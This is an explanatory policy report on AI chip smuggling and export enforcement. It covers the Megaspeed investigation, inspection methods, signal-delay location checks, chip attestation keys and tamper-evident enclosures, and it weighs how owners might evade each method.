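The US government confirmed in November 2026 that it was investigating Megaspeed over chip exports (The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026)). The Justice Department is leading the criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Nothing has been proved. Dent wrote in October in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (2026) that US officials had reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers. Megaspeed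 has since announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips.

This case also began with ordinary monitoring. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports a joint statement in which the two departments said Commerce started looking at the company in 2024, after its own monitoring raised concerns. Two years later, officials and Nvidia still had no agreed public account of where the chips were.

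Location data would probably have helped more here than in any other case, because the dispute is about where 50,000 particular chips are. Regular checks would have shown which ones were running in Malaysia, but not whether the rest had been diverted. If Nvidia is right that the missing chips were in warehouses, they would have failed the check just as chips in Shenzhen would. Commerce would have known much sooner which serial numbers to ask about, but someone would still have had to look for the chips in person.

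### The case for better ordinary enforcement first

Tips, BIS monitoring and customs officers exposed most of these cases without any new function in the chips. Grunewald finds that in most of them, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear business use for and still received them. One could reasonably conclude that BIS and the sellers should carry out their existing checks properly before Congress asks chipmakers to add new functions to their chips.

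BIS has had little money for that job. Its budget was $191 million when CNAS examined it in 2025, and only about $55 million of that went to export enforcement, for every kind of controlled technology and every destination. By comparison, CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from just three reported deals. The White House asked for a BIS budget of $313 million for 2026 and $450 million for 2027. BIS has also had few staff abroad. In 2023, a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

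CNAS argues that better enforcement could pay for itself, since several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. It also wants Congress to reward informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties their information produces, and its programme has helped collect at least $7 billion since 2011. A similar reward could work well for chips, because a large smuggling scheme needs brokers, warehouse staff and data-centre technicians, any of whom might report it.

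Other proposals focus on how chips reach the buyer. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* recommends that the government certify chip distributors, require sellers to use approved shipping companies that report to BIS, and replace paper waybills with digital ones. These measures would cover the period before chips are installed, which location checks miss.

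Past cases are weaker evidence for this view than they seem, because they include only the schemes that ordinary enforcement discovered. If Epoch's median guess is right, three-quarters of the smuggling has stayed hidden. Slow enforcement is also a problem, since investigators spent years on Megaspeed and Nvidia releases a new generation of chips roughly every year or two.

Researchers who want more ordinary enforcement generally don't oppose location checks either. CNAS proposes both, and notes that BIS could make licences conditional on foreign owners periodically proving that their chips are not in China. That would need no new law. The disagreement is about which to fund first, and it depends on how well each kind of inspection works.

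### Comparing the inspection methods

In their September 2026 paper, Avellar and Grunewald rated checks that could be introduced within about a year. The table lists those that do not need new chip functions. They also rated timed location checks highly effective. All the ratings are judgements, not measured detection rates.

| Check | How it works | Effectiveness | Intrusion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
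| On-site inspection | Inspectors compare a sample of serial numbers with the records | High | Invasive | Expensive, and the owner can stage it |
| Fixed-camera video | Certified cameras show the chips to a remote inspector | Medium | Mostly during installation | AI-generated video |
| Directed video walkthrough | Staff carry a camera wherever the auditor tells them | Medium | Relatively invasive | The owner's staff hold the camera |
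| Paper trail | An auditor follows sampled chips through contracts, waybills and delivery logs | Low | Not invasive | Forgery, and resale to companies outside US reach |
| Random return request | The owner must send a named chip to a US office within a day or two | High | Relatively invasive | Needs a register of chips and their owners |
| Audit of customer checks | An accredited auditor reviews how the seller vetted its buyers | Medium | Not invasive | Cannot show where chips go after the sale |

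Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants showed inspectors dummy servers, so on-site inspection deserves its high rating only if the inspectors test the machines. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment runs and examining the labels for tampering. They also recommend verifying the identity of everyone present, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. The best confirmation would be attestation from a sample of chips, but the inspection would then rely on the same feature as the location check.

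Inspectors also need to look for the right thing. A news account quoted by Epoch describes a broker's $120 million order that was large enough to trigger a compulsory site visit by Nvidia staff, who wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch counts the 2,400 chips in that order as smuggled.

Video costs less because nobody has to travel. Fixed cameras would each hold a certificate that proves where the footage came from, and each would be in view of another so that the owner could not cover one unnoticed. In a video walkthrough, the auditor might ask staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code that the auditor has just read out. Such requests used to protect well against a recording, but they are less effective now that software can alter live video, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding laser scanners that detect movement around the machines.

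They expect paper trails to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. A false customs declaration is among the simplest forgeries, yet Malaysian officers still had to find the servers physically. Documents are more useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers.

With return requests, BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a central register and give each chip's owner 24 to 48 hours to send it by an established courier to a US embassy or consulate. Staff there would check the chip and send it back. The method needs few requests when a large share of the chips is missing. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips had really been missing, each request would have had a 37% chance of naming one of them. Five requests would have had a 90% chance of naming at least one missing chip, and ten would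 have had a 99% chance. If only 1% of the chips were missing, BIS would need about 230 requests for a 90% chance.

A smuggler who still controlled the chips could meet the deadline by flying one from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur, which takes about four hours, and handing it to the courier in Malaysia. Doing this for hundreds of chips, or for chips already sold to someone else, would be far more difficult. Avellar and Grunewald consider the burden on honest owners small because data centres already replace faulty chips, and cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. The newest Blackwell systems pack dozens of chips into one liquid-cooled rack, where removing a chip may be more disruptive.

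BIS does not have the staff to do all this work, so Avellar and Grunewald want it to accredit private auditors, much as governments rely on private accountants to examine company books. No such system exists for chip exports. It could expand quickly if exporters paid for it, and a seller could make access to the data centre a condition of the sale. But an auditor whom the exporter chooses and pays has a reason not to find problems. BIS would need to assign the auditors itself, or repeat enough of their inspections to catch the lenient ones.

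Inspectors can easily miss what they have not been told about. In the 1980s the IAEA focused on the nuclear sites Iraq had declared and failed to detect its secret weapons programme. The agency later began combining inspections with other information about each country. Avellar and Grunewald draw the same lesson for chips. They would use timed checks as a continuous first screen, follow up anomalies with video, and reserve site visits for the most suspicious cases.

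### Measuring the missing share

Liaw's trial may establish how much of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China, and a published list of Megaspeed's chips by site and serial number would do much to settle the dispute over that company. Neither would show how much smuggling has gone undetected. More cases and interviews with sellers cannot show this either, because researchers would still have to guess what fraction of the smuggling they were seeing.

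A random sample would avoid the guess. Suppose Commerce randomly selected 1,000 serial numbers from all the AI chips exported to Southeast Asia since 2023 and required the owners to account for each chip, through a signed reply from the chip or a visit from an inspector. If 50 were missing, the best estimate of the missing share would be 5%, plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points. That is far more precise than a range whose top is more than five times its bottom.

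Commerce would then have to investigate those 50 individually, since an owner might have scrapped a chip or resold it lawfully. The sample would also miss chips that smugglers bought inside the United States, as in the Hao Global case, so a second sample would have to cover domestic sales to small resellers. The main obstacle is the list itself, because nobody is yet responsible for tracking chips through resale. CSET's researchers want to create that job. Commerce could start with the chips whose owners it can already identify, and count how many of those owners can show that they still have them.

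## Whether signal delay can show where a chip is

An owner can show that it still has a chip by letting an inspector in or, much more cheaply, by having the chip answer a message over the internet. The answer has to show roughly where the chip is and be hard for the owner to fake. Satellite positioning and internet addresses, the two obvious methods, are too easy to fake.

A phone works out its position from satellite signals and reports it. An AI chip would need an added receiver to do the same, and the signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The owner would also control the receiver, and GPS signals can be faked. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites researchers who did this with about $200 of equipment.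 Encrypted signals are harder to fake but are mostly for military use. A later design document, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips* and based on interviews with seven academics, suggests using authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo satellites as an extra check near borders, though the owner would still have to agree to install an antenna.

Commercial databases match internet addresses to places, but an address belongs to a connection, not to a chip. If a company in Shanghai passes its traffic through a rented server in Singapore, the database will show Singapore. Brass and Aarne consider this kind of location check good enough only for companies that would spend little on cheating and strongly want to avoid getting caught.

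Delay-based location verification relies instead on a limit that no owner can change, the maximum speed of a signal.

### From a reply time to a distance

A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and uses its own clock to measure how long the exchange took. The landmark never reuses a number, so the chip's owner cannot prepare signed answers in advance.

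Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. That is 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so the greatest possible distance D between the landmark and the chip is:

D = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

A chip that replies after 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, and each extra millisecond in the round trip adds 100 kilometres to that limit. The chip could be much closer, because the formula counts all delay as travel time, including delay from a bad connection or from the chip computing its signature.

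The design document avoids part of this problem by separating the identity check from the timing. The chip first proves its identity and sets up an encrypted connection. Each landmark then sends a series of short messages, typically 20, and keeps only the fastest reply, which congestion has affected least. Most AI chips cannot run this exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server handles it and passes on what the AI chip has signed. This processor must not be able to sign anything on its own.

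In some versions, the chip instead measures its own distance from well-known servers. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that an owner could then impersonate those servers inside a private data centre. The chip would need to authenticate the servers, just as they authenticate the chip.

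A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one is almost no evidence of where it is, because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 kilometres instead of 7,500. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is nine times as far from Seoul. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so a reply that takes longer than 200 milliseconds could have come from anywhere.

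An enforcer therefore needs one fast reply from the chip to a landmark in a permitted country. If the reply is fast enough, the chip cannot be in China. A slow reply is inconclusive, because the chip may be in China or in Osaka on a congested line.

Several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes an alternative that uses past measurements to estimate how likely the chip is to be in each region. The design document similarly uses the timing of messages between landmarks to draw a curve of distance against delay that includes about 95% of the results. The curve gives a smaller area than the physical limit does, which makes it more useful for telling an inspector where to start looking. The physical limit is safer for deciding that a chip is not in China, because the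 curve leaves out about 5% of measurements.

### Why the landmark has to be near

Brass and Aarne illustrate the method with real network timings. In their example, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The signal takes 4.665 milliseconds one way. At 200 kilometres per millisecond, that puts the chip within 933 kilometres of Osaka. Shanghai is roughly 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, so they conclude that the chip is not plausibly in China.

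If the company resells the chip to a restricted buyer in Shanghai, a message between the chip and Osaka takes 24.24 milliseconds one way, which means the chip is within 4,848 kilometres of Osaka. That circle contains all of Japan and nearly all of China. The result gives investigators a reason to ask where the chip is, but it does not show that the chip is in Shanghai.

The circle in the Tokyo case only narrowly excludes China. The nearest Chinese territory, at the border with Russia and North Korea, is about 960 kilometres from Osaka, and slightly more than a tenth of a millisecond of extra delay each way would have put it inside the circle. The circle already includes part of North Korea, which Brass and Aarne discount because a signal from a chip there would be very unlikely to reach Osaka in under 5 milliseconds.

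Radio waves and lasers also carry signals faster than fibre does, travelling through air or space at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A regulator who wanted a bound that nobody could beat would have to use that figure. The check could then show only that the honest chip in Tokyo was within 4.665 × 300 = 1,400 kilometres of Osaka. That radius reaches just past Shanghai, so the chip would no longer pass. Based on their own trials with real timings, Brass and Aarne think that using the higher speed might fail honest chips more than half the time.

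Closer landmarks solve most of this problem. If a landmark in Tokyo received the reply after a one-millisecond round trip, the chip would be within 150 kilometres of it, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum.

How close a landmark must be to a chip depends on how far the landmark is from China. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest part of China, so a landmark there could confirm that a chip is outside China if it replied within 19 milliseconds at fibre speed, or about 12 at the stricter speed. That should be easy for most data centres in peninsular Malaysia. Taipei is about 180 kilometres from the mainland, which leaves less than two milliseconds for the round trip. The design document singles out Taiwan and South Korea as places that need especially dense coverage. The design does not need landmarks inside China, where the authorities could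 tamper with them, because the aim is to confirm that chips are in permitted countries.

The method is much less useful for telling neighbouring permitted countries apart. Johor Bahru is less than 30 kilometres from central Singapore, so a check accurate to 100 kilometres cannot show which side of the border a server is on. If a licence names a data centre in Singapore and the owner moves the chips to Johor, the check could not detect the move.

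### What the tests have shown

Researchers have been locating ordinary internet computers this way since at least 2004. The design document cites a European test by Kohls and Diaz with a median error below 100 kilometres using 80 landmarks. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), by Peiyao Sheng and colleagues, focused on the United States, where it used 450 landmarks, and reports similar accuracy over a large part of the area it covered. Its method tolerates some landmarks that report false times. Brass and Aarne give a much wider range for delay-based methods in general, from 10 to 1,000 kilometres. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives an expected accuracy of about 50 miles (80 kilometres), which is fair for a well-covered region but optimistic elsewhere.

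There is less evidence from AI chips. Transformer reports a demonstration of the method on Nvidia's H100 that used landmark servers on Google Cloud Run, a service anyone can rent. Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype successful but "rudimentary". Neither account names the team or gives the accuracy of its location estimates. The prototype is therefore good evidence that an H100 can identify itself to a remote server that times the reply, but not that officials could rely on the result in a dispute with an owner.

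In June 2026, Alpay and Alpay published measurements from a test in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented several Nvidia GPUs and tried to confirm the GPUs' locations without help from Nvidia or the cloud provider. They used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement probes at registered locations, which they did not have to build or pay to maintain.

Their results show how much the landmarks matter:

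- In an early run, 30 distant landmarks gave a circle with a radius of 3,168 kilometres. This ruled out cities such as New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik, although the machine was supposed to be in Sofia.
- For a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 168 probes gave a position within 44 kilometres of the claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations that the researchers tried. The nearest probe had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which limits the distance to 79 kilometres.
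- For a V100, an older chip in an area with fewer probes, the position was within 270 kilometres of the claimed site. The researchers again ruled out all 11 false locations.

A 169th probe in the B200 test recorded a reply faster than physics allows, apparently because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. The researchers discarded it because its result contradicted all the others. With only three or four landmarks near a chip, a wrongly registered one would be harder to spot, so an official system would also have to check its landmarks' locations.

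These figures are encouraging for honest owners, but they come from a few rented machines whose operators were not trying to mislead anyone. The probes also timed replies from the host computer, not signed replies from the GPU inside it. The researchers therefore recorded a physical fingerprint of the GPU and bound it to the network measurements in a certificate.

Nvidia has more data than anyone else. According to The Standard, one of its officials told Reuters that its software locates chips about as well as other internet-based services do. Nvidia could use signal delay to estimate the location of every GPU enrolled in Fleet Intelligence, compare the results with its customers' records, and publish how often the method put an honest customer's chip in the wrong country. That error rate would be much more useful to Congress than another small demonstration.

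### False alarms and deliberate delays

Network faults and repairs will make some chips fail the check even though they are at their declared location. The design document therefore proposes flagging a chip only after a consistent pattern of suspicious readings over hours or days, and then comparing the result with other evidence, such as the route the chip's messages took.

Repeating the check greatly reduces false alarms if the faults are random. Suppose officials check a million chips every day, all of which are where their owners say they are. If each chip has a 1% chance of failing, the checks would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day. If officials waited for three failures in a row, the chance of a false alarm for any one chip would fall to 0.01³, or one in a million, so they could expect about one false alarm across all the chips every three days.

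Real network faults can affect many chips at once. When a data centre changes its internet provider, thousands of chips may fail the location check together for a week. That is still only one problem to investigate, and a phone call may settle it, so officials would do better to group the failures by building before deciding whom to call.

They could also compare each chip's response time with its past response times. If a chip has replied in 4 milliseconds for months and suddenly takes 30, someone may have moved it. Brass and Aarne credit this idea to the researcher Lennart Heim. They caution that a change in routing could also increase the delay. Still, the increase might be detectable even from a landmark too far away to confirm that the chip is in a permitted location.

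Owners can also slow their chips' replies on purpose, which enlarges the area where the chips could be. AI Frontiers notes that this area might be suspiciously broad, perhaps the whole globe. Brass and Aarne propose a fixed time limit, after which the check fails whatever the cause. A smuggler then gains nothing by adding delay, but an honest company with a poor connection has to prove where its chips are in another way.

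Well-resourced owners can distort timings in other ways, some of which make a chip seem closer to a landmark than it is. Brass and Aarne conclude that even the best delay-based methods will not always work against such owners. They still expect the checks to deter companies that fear discovery and to raise costs for governments that do not. They compare the checks to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through.

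Comparing location checks to spam filters is reasonable for detecting smugglers but less so for deterring them. A spam filter blocks the message, while a failed location check only prompts someone to investigate. A shell company that plans to dissolve in six months has little to fear from an inquiry that takes a year. The checks will deter such companies only if BIS can follow up quickly, for example by stopping further shipments to the same buyer.

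### Landmark numbers and costs

Published cost estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they describe different systems. The table compares Brass and Aarne's estimate with a later one, which Transformer attributes to IAPS and which Avellar and Grunewald also use.

| | Estimate of 2024 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark servers | Several dozen at most | 100 to 500 |
| Cost of each server | $1,500 to $3,000 to set up, then $2,000 to $6,500 a year | About $25,000 a year |
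| Firmware | No separate figure | Under $1 million |
| Total | Under $1 million to set up and run for several years | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus firmware |

Fifty servers at the 2024 prices would cost $75,000 to $150,000 to set up and $100,000 to $325,000 a year to run. Over three years, they would cost $375,000 to $1.1 million, roughly the same as Brass and Aarne's total. Brass and Aarne called their prices "extremely tentative".

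The later estimate uses a much larger number of servers and a much higher price for each. The extra servers are probably meant to locate chips more precisely. A few dozen landmarks may be enough to show that most chips are not in China, since whole continents are far from any restricted country. Locating chips to within 100 kilometres takes hundreds, judging by the 450 that Sheng and colleagues used in the United States alone. AI Frontiers, by contrast, cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide.

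Neither Transformer nor Avellar and Grunewald break down the $25,000. Some of it may pay for security and fast connections, which Brass and Aarne also recommend, though they may have underestimated the cost. Renting servers from cloud companies, as the H100 demonstration did, would be cheaper. But the design document prefers data centres connected directly to local internet providers, because a cloud company's private network can add misleading delays. Landmarks on rented cloud servers may therefore produce more false alarms.

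Even $12.5 million a year, spread over a million exported chips, is $12.50 per chip per year, for hardware that costs tens of thousands of dollars. The cost warnings that engineers gave Semiconductor Engineering concern other kinds of tracking. Mike Borza of Synopsys warned of "huge costs" for systems that rely on maps of Wi-Fi and other radio signals. Erik Wood of Infineon calculated in 2020 that adding location tracking in secure factory rooms would raise the price of a $2 microcontroller to $5. A timed check on an AI chip needs neither radio maps nor secure rooms, and a $3 increase would be negligible at an AI chip's price.

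The larger expense will probably be staff to investigate failed checks and the time owners spend changing firewalls and explaining outages. If each investigation cost $1,000, then 12,500 of them a year would cost as much as the largest landmark network.

### CSET's case for an independent operator

In the most recent detailed assessment, a September 2026 report, CSET judged each way of locating chips by its verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It found ping-based checks and physical inspections the most feasible. It judged ping-based checks more robust than inventory software, video inspections, requests to mail chips in and other kinds of geolocation. It also found them more cost-effective than physical inspections, an advantage that would grow as companies install more chips.

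This differs somewhat from Avellar and Grunewald, who rate mail-in requests and timed checks as equally effective. CSET has the better argument for routine monitoring, because a server can check the same chip every day, while mailing it to an embassy that often would be impractical. Mailing in a chip gives stronger evidence about that one chip, since someone can physically examine it. CSET would use inspections to follow up leads from the timed checks.

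It calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial", which is more cautious than Brass and Aarne's "relatively cheap", though the method is affordable by either assessment.

CSET prefers a centralised system, in which a single body would track chips through resale and have to report any that were in the wrong place. A trusted third party certified by BIS would run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. Avellar and Grunewald would instead have chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD run the landmark servers.

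Chipmakers have a conflict of interest, because one that reports a diverted chip may lose a customer and reveal that its checks on that customer were poor. An independent operator would have less reason to ignore diversion, but it would still depend on the chipmakers for firmware and for the certificates that identify each chip. Its security would matter as much as its independence, because it would hold a list of where most of the world's exported AI chips are, which foreign intelligence services would want.

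If policymakers choose to require location checks, CSET recommends letting each responsible company use the method it prefers while the industry develops and tests solutions, rather than having BIS impose this system immediately. BIS could then mandate whatever worked best or continue to let companies choose. This approach is close to the menu of methods in the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act. If companies choose what to report, each will describe its own method as a success. Such a trial would therefore be most informative if BIS required every company to report the same things, such as how many chips failed a check and how many of those it later found.

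CSET has a cautiously favourable view of the checks themselves, which it expects to generate leads and make smuggling harder. But it also says they have significant shortcomings, which limit their net value and have received too little attention. Supporters of the bill have tended to respond to the claim that the checks are dangerous, and have said less about how many chips would never reply.

### Chips that cannot reply

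Timed checks cannot locate a chip between export and installation, when many smugglers move the goods. BIS could narrow this gap by setting a deadline for each exported chip's first reply. With a 90-day deadline, a server sent straight from the port to Shenzhen would trigger an alert once the deadline passed, which is slow but much faster than waiting for an informant.

Chips also go offline for legitimate reasons after installation. The design document would require owners to report when they resell or retire a chip, so that officials could tell expected silence from suspicious silence. If an owner lied, officials would at least have a record of the false report.

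Some data centres never connect their chips to the internet, usually for security. Trade associations have cited these "air-gapped" sites as a reason companies could not comply with the Chip Security Act. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that such sites could use the audits or company certificates that the bill also accepts. This answers the legal objection, but smugglers could claim to run an air-gapped site to avoid the timed check. BIS could prevent this by approving such sites before export and inspecting them more often.

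Isolated machines can also monitor each other. Mark Tehranipoor, a University of Florida professor who co-founded the security company Caspia Technologies, described to Semiconductor Engineering a system in which neighbouring machines regularly contact one another and detect when one is removed. The system shows only that the machines are still together, so an owner could move the whole group without raising an alarm.

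Older chips are a larger problem because so many are already in use. Nvidia planned to offer its location feature first on Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation than the Hopper and Ampere generations. TechInformed reports that the company was exploring options for older hardware. But the owner of a smuggled chip would have no reason to install an update that adds the feature.

For chips that lack suitable attestation, researchers have tried to replace the secret key with a fingerprint of the hardware. Alpay and Alpay measured tiny differences in how long each part of a GPU takes to read from memory. The pattern barely changed during six hours at full load, and it distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 every time. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel also achieved up to 100% accuracy in small tests. They argue that with fingerprints, verification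 would not depend on keys that an owner might extract.

An export-control system would have to tell one H100 from hundreds of thousands of others, which is much harder than telling two different products apart. Alpay and Alpay did not test this but cite earlier research on GPUs of the same model. Someone would also have to record each chip's fingerprint while its location was known, so the method could not identify chips that smugglers have already moved.

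## Whether a chip can be trusted when its owner wants to cheat

A timed check measures the distance to whatever signs the reply. If the owner of an H100 could copy its secret key into an ordinary computer, that computer could stay in Johor and answer every challenge while the H100 went to Shenzhen. The signature would be valid and the timing accurate, but the check would place the H100 in the wrong country. Every remote check therefore assumes that the right chip is replying and that nobody has tampered with it. Both assumptions depend on how well the chip resists attacks by its owner, who may have it for years and can use any tools they can afford.

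### How a chip proves its identity

An AI chip identifies itself with a pair of linked numbers called keys. It signs messages with the private key, which stays inside the chip. Anyone can use the public key to check those signatures, but not to forge them. According to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, Nvidia burns a different private key into the fuses of every H100 during production. These fuses are circuit elements that the factory can set only once, so a software update cannot replace the key.

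Anyone can generate a pair of keys on a laptop, so a public key does not show what kind of device holds the private one. Nvidia's certificate authority therefore vouches for each H100's public key by issuing a certificate for it. A landmark server checks that Nvidia signed the certificate, then uses the public key in it to check the chip's reply.

Nvidia's documentation for one of its network switch trays describes a longer chain of certificates. A root authority certifies a second authority, which certifies an authority at each factory, and that authority certifies the devices made there. If one factory's signing key leaked, Nvidia could stop accepting that factory's certificates without affecting devices from other factories, though it would have to recertify the genuine devices from that factory.

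The damage from a leaked key depends on whether it belongs to a chip or a factory. A thief with one H100's key can impersonate only that H100, so a smuggler who wanted to hide 1,000 missing chips would need 1,000 keys. With a factory's key, a thief could certify any number of chips that do not exist. Officials could detect those forgeries with a register of every public key Nvidia had issued, but the register would not reveal a key copied from a real chip, because that key is genuine. Officials could detect the copy by asking the owner to send in the chip, since the owner would have only the decoy.

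Scher and Thiergart say the main security issue for remote location checks is protecting the private key. Tee and Happel, citing an Nvidia white paper, point out that Nvidia did not design its chips' confidential-computing functions to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports research showing that attackers with physical access can defeat current protections of this kind.

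Outsiders also have trouble judging how good Nvidia's protections are. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct the design from scattered sources and experiments, and filled some gaps with reasoned speculation. A regulator that relied on these keys would need much more information from Nvidia than the company has published.

### Tamper evidence, tamper resistance and tamper response

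Designers can protect a chip from its owner in several ways. Tamper evidence means that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find, such as a broken seal. Tamper resistance makes interference slower and more expensive, for example by putting the security circuits inside the main chip, where an attacker needs advanced laboratory equipment to reach them. With tamper response, the device detects interference and reacts, usually by erasing its keys.

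Some companies already sell small security processors with tamper response. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, for ARIA, April 2025) reports that four such devices, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines, had the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of them at that time, although someone had broken an older IBM model. Neither company publishes much about its defences, so it is unclear how well the devices would withstand an attack by a government laboratory.

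Tamper evidence is simpler to build because it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, but it works only if someone checks for it. Nuclear inspectors use seals and round-the-clock cameras, which Petrie and Aarne think would be fairly easy to adapt to data centres, where there are usually cameras already. They acknowledge that people have apparently defeated some Cold War seals. A smuggler might get past a few seals unnoticed, but doing so across a large part of a data centre would be much harder.

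Repairs are a bigger problem for AI hardware than for stored nuclear material. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. Some interruptions require a technician to open a server, which breaks a seal for a legitimate reason. Inspectors would need a procedure for approving repairs and resealing machines, or an owner could pass off tampering as maintenance.

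### Sealed enclosures for AI hardware

More ambitious designs, such as flexHEG, put AI chips in a sealed enclosure with sensors. In one version, a circuit measures the electrical resistance of a fine conducting mesh inside the walls. Cutting through a wall damages the mesh and changes its resistance, which triggers the tamper response. A battery keeps the sensors working if the owner unplugs the machine. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device also send a regular "all OK" signal, so that inspectors can follow up if it stops.

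Heat makes an AI chip harder to protect from tampering than a small security processor. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and an air-cooled enclosure has to let air through while keeping tools out. Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path to the inside. In a liquid-cooled machine, coolant could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the enclosure's wall. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cautions that developers have not yet tested anti-tamper techniques extensively on high-performance AI chips.

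The enclosure could hold anything from a single chip to a whole rack. A larger one is quicker to design because it does not have to fit a particular product closely. But a single breach then exposes many chips, and opening the enclosure to replace one failed chip defeats the purpose of sealing it. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the probability that at least one chip in a 72-chip rack fails within four years is 1 − 0.9955^(72 × 4), or 73%.

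Manufacturers could seal spare chips into each rack. If failures are independent, four spares per rack would be enough for about 99 racks in 100 over those four years. Spares suit Nvidia's 72-chip racks better than Google's systems, because Nvidia's chips connect through central switches, whereas a dead chip in Google's systems can disrupt the routes between its neighbours. The calculation leaves out pumps, cables and network cards, which also fail.

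Another approach avoids storing the key. A physically unclonable function measures small manufacturing differences and computes a key from them. If it measures the electrical properties of the mesh, breaking through the wall changes them, and the key is lost. This needs no battery, but computing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless sensors are also running. Losing the key disables only what depends on it. A designer could use the key to encrypt the chip's firmware, but many chips run the same firmware, so one leaked copy could undo the protection for all of them.

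CNAS proposes building much of the protection into a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was genuine and up to date, so an owner could not keep using an old version with a known flaw. Nvidia already has some of the parts. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each of its GPUs contains 10 to 40 small management processors, and the company appears to have used mathematical proofs to check their security software. These proofs do not show that the hardware can withstand a physical attack.

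Besides ARIA, charities have paid for some of the early work. At the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025), a hardware developer described eight trials of physically destroying GPUs as a last defence against key theft, supported by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Good Forever Foundation. The results were mixed, and the trials tested only the destruction of the chip. The sensors that would trigger it were left for later work.

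At least one company, TamperSec, is also working in the field. In a job advertisement posted by jonathan h on LessWrong, it says it develops enclosures that prevent even nanometre-sized changes to AI chips. The advertisement includes no test results to support this.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to AI data centres would take two to ten person-years, and that operators could start using the adapted methods within one to three years. That is a small project for the chip industry. The main obstacle so far has probably been that no customer or regulator has required it.

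### Which protection is enough for which owner

How much protection a chip needs depends on how much its owner would spend on cheating and how much the owner fears getting caught. CNAS used these two factors to distinguish three grades of adversary, and Brass and Aarne applied those grades to location checks in their paper for IAPS.

A minimal adversary spends little on cheating and very much wants to avoid getting caught. Brass and Aarne give American technology companies as an example and think basic security is enough for them. Petrie and Aarne are less trusting and treat AI companies under domestic regulation as covert adversaries. They cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped alter cars to wrongly pass emissions tests. They expect such a company to tamper with only a few chips, which it could plausibly report as lost. For a closely supervised company, ordinary attestation is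 probably enough if the supervisor also investigates unusual losses.

A covert adversary will spend substantial sums but still needs to look honest. Brass and Aarne put international shell companies in this group and say that checks on them require "exceptionally secure" software or hardware. CNAS thinks tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. That seems right for a shell company that wants to keep buying chips, because it would have to show inspectors the chips it already has with their seals intact. A broken seal, like a failed location check, would do less to deter a company that is about to dissolve.

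For export controls, the covert adversary matters most. A company that uses smuggled chips openly in China has no reason to fake a reply. A fake reply is useful only while officials still believe the chip is in Malaysia, and the person who needs it is usually a middleman with a business to protect.

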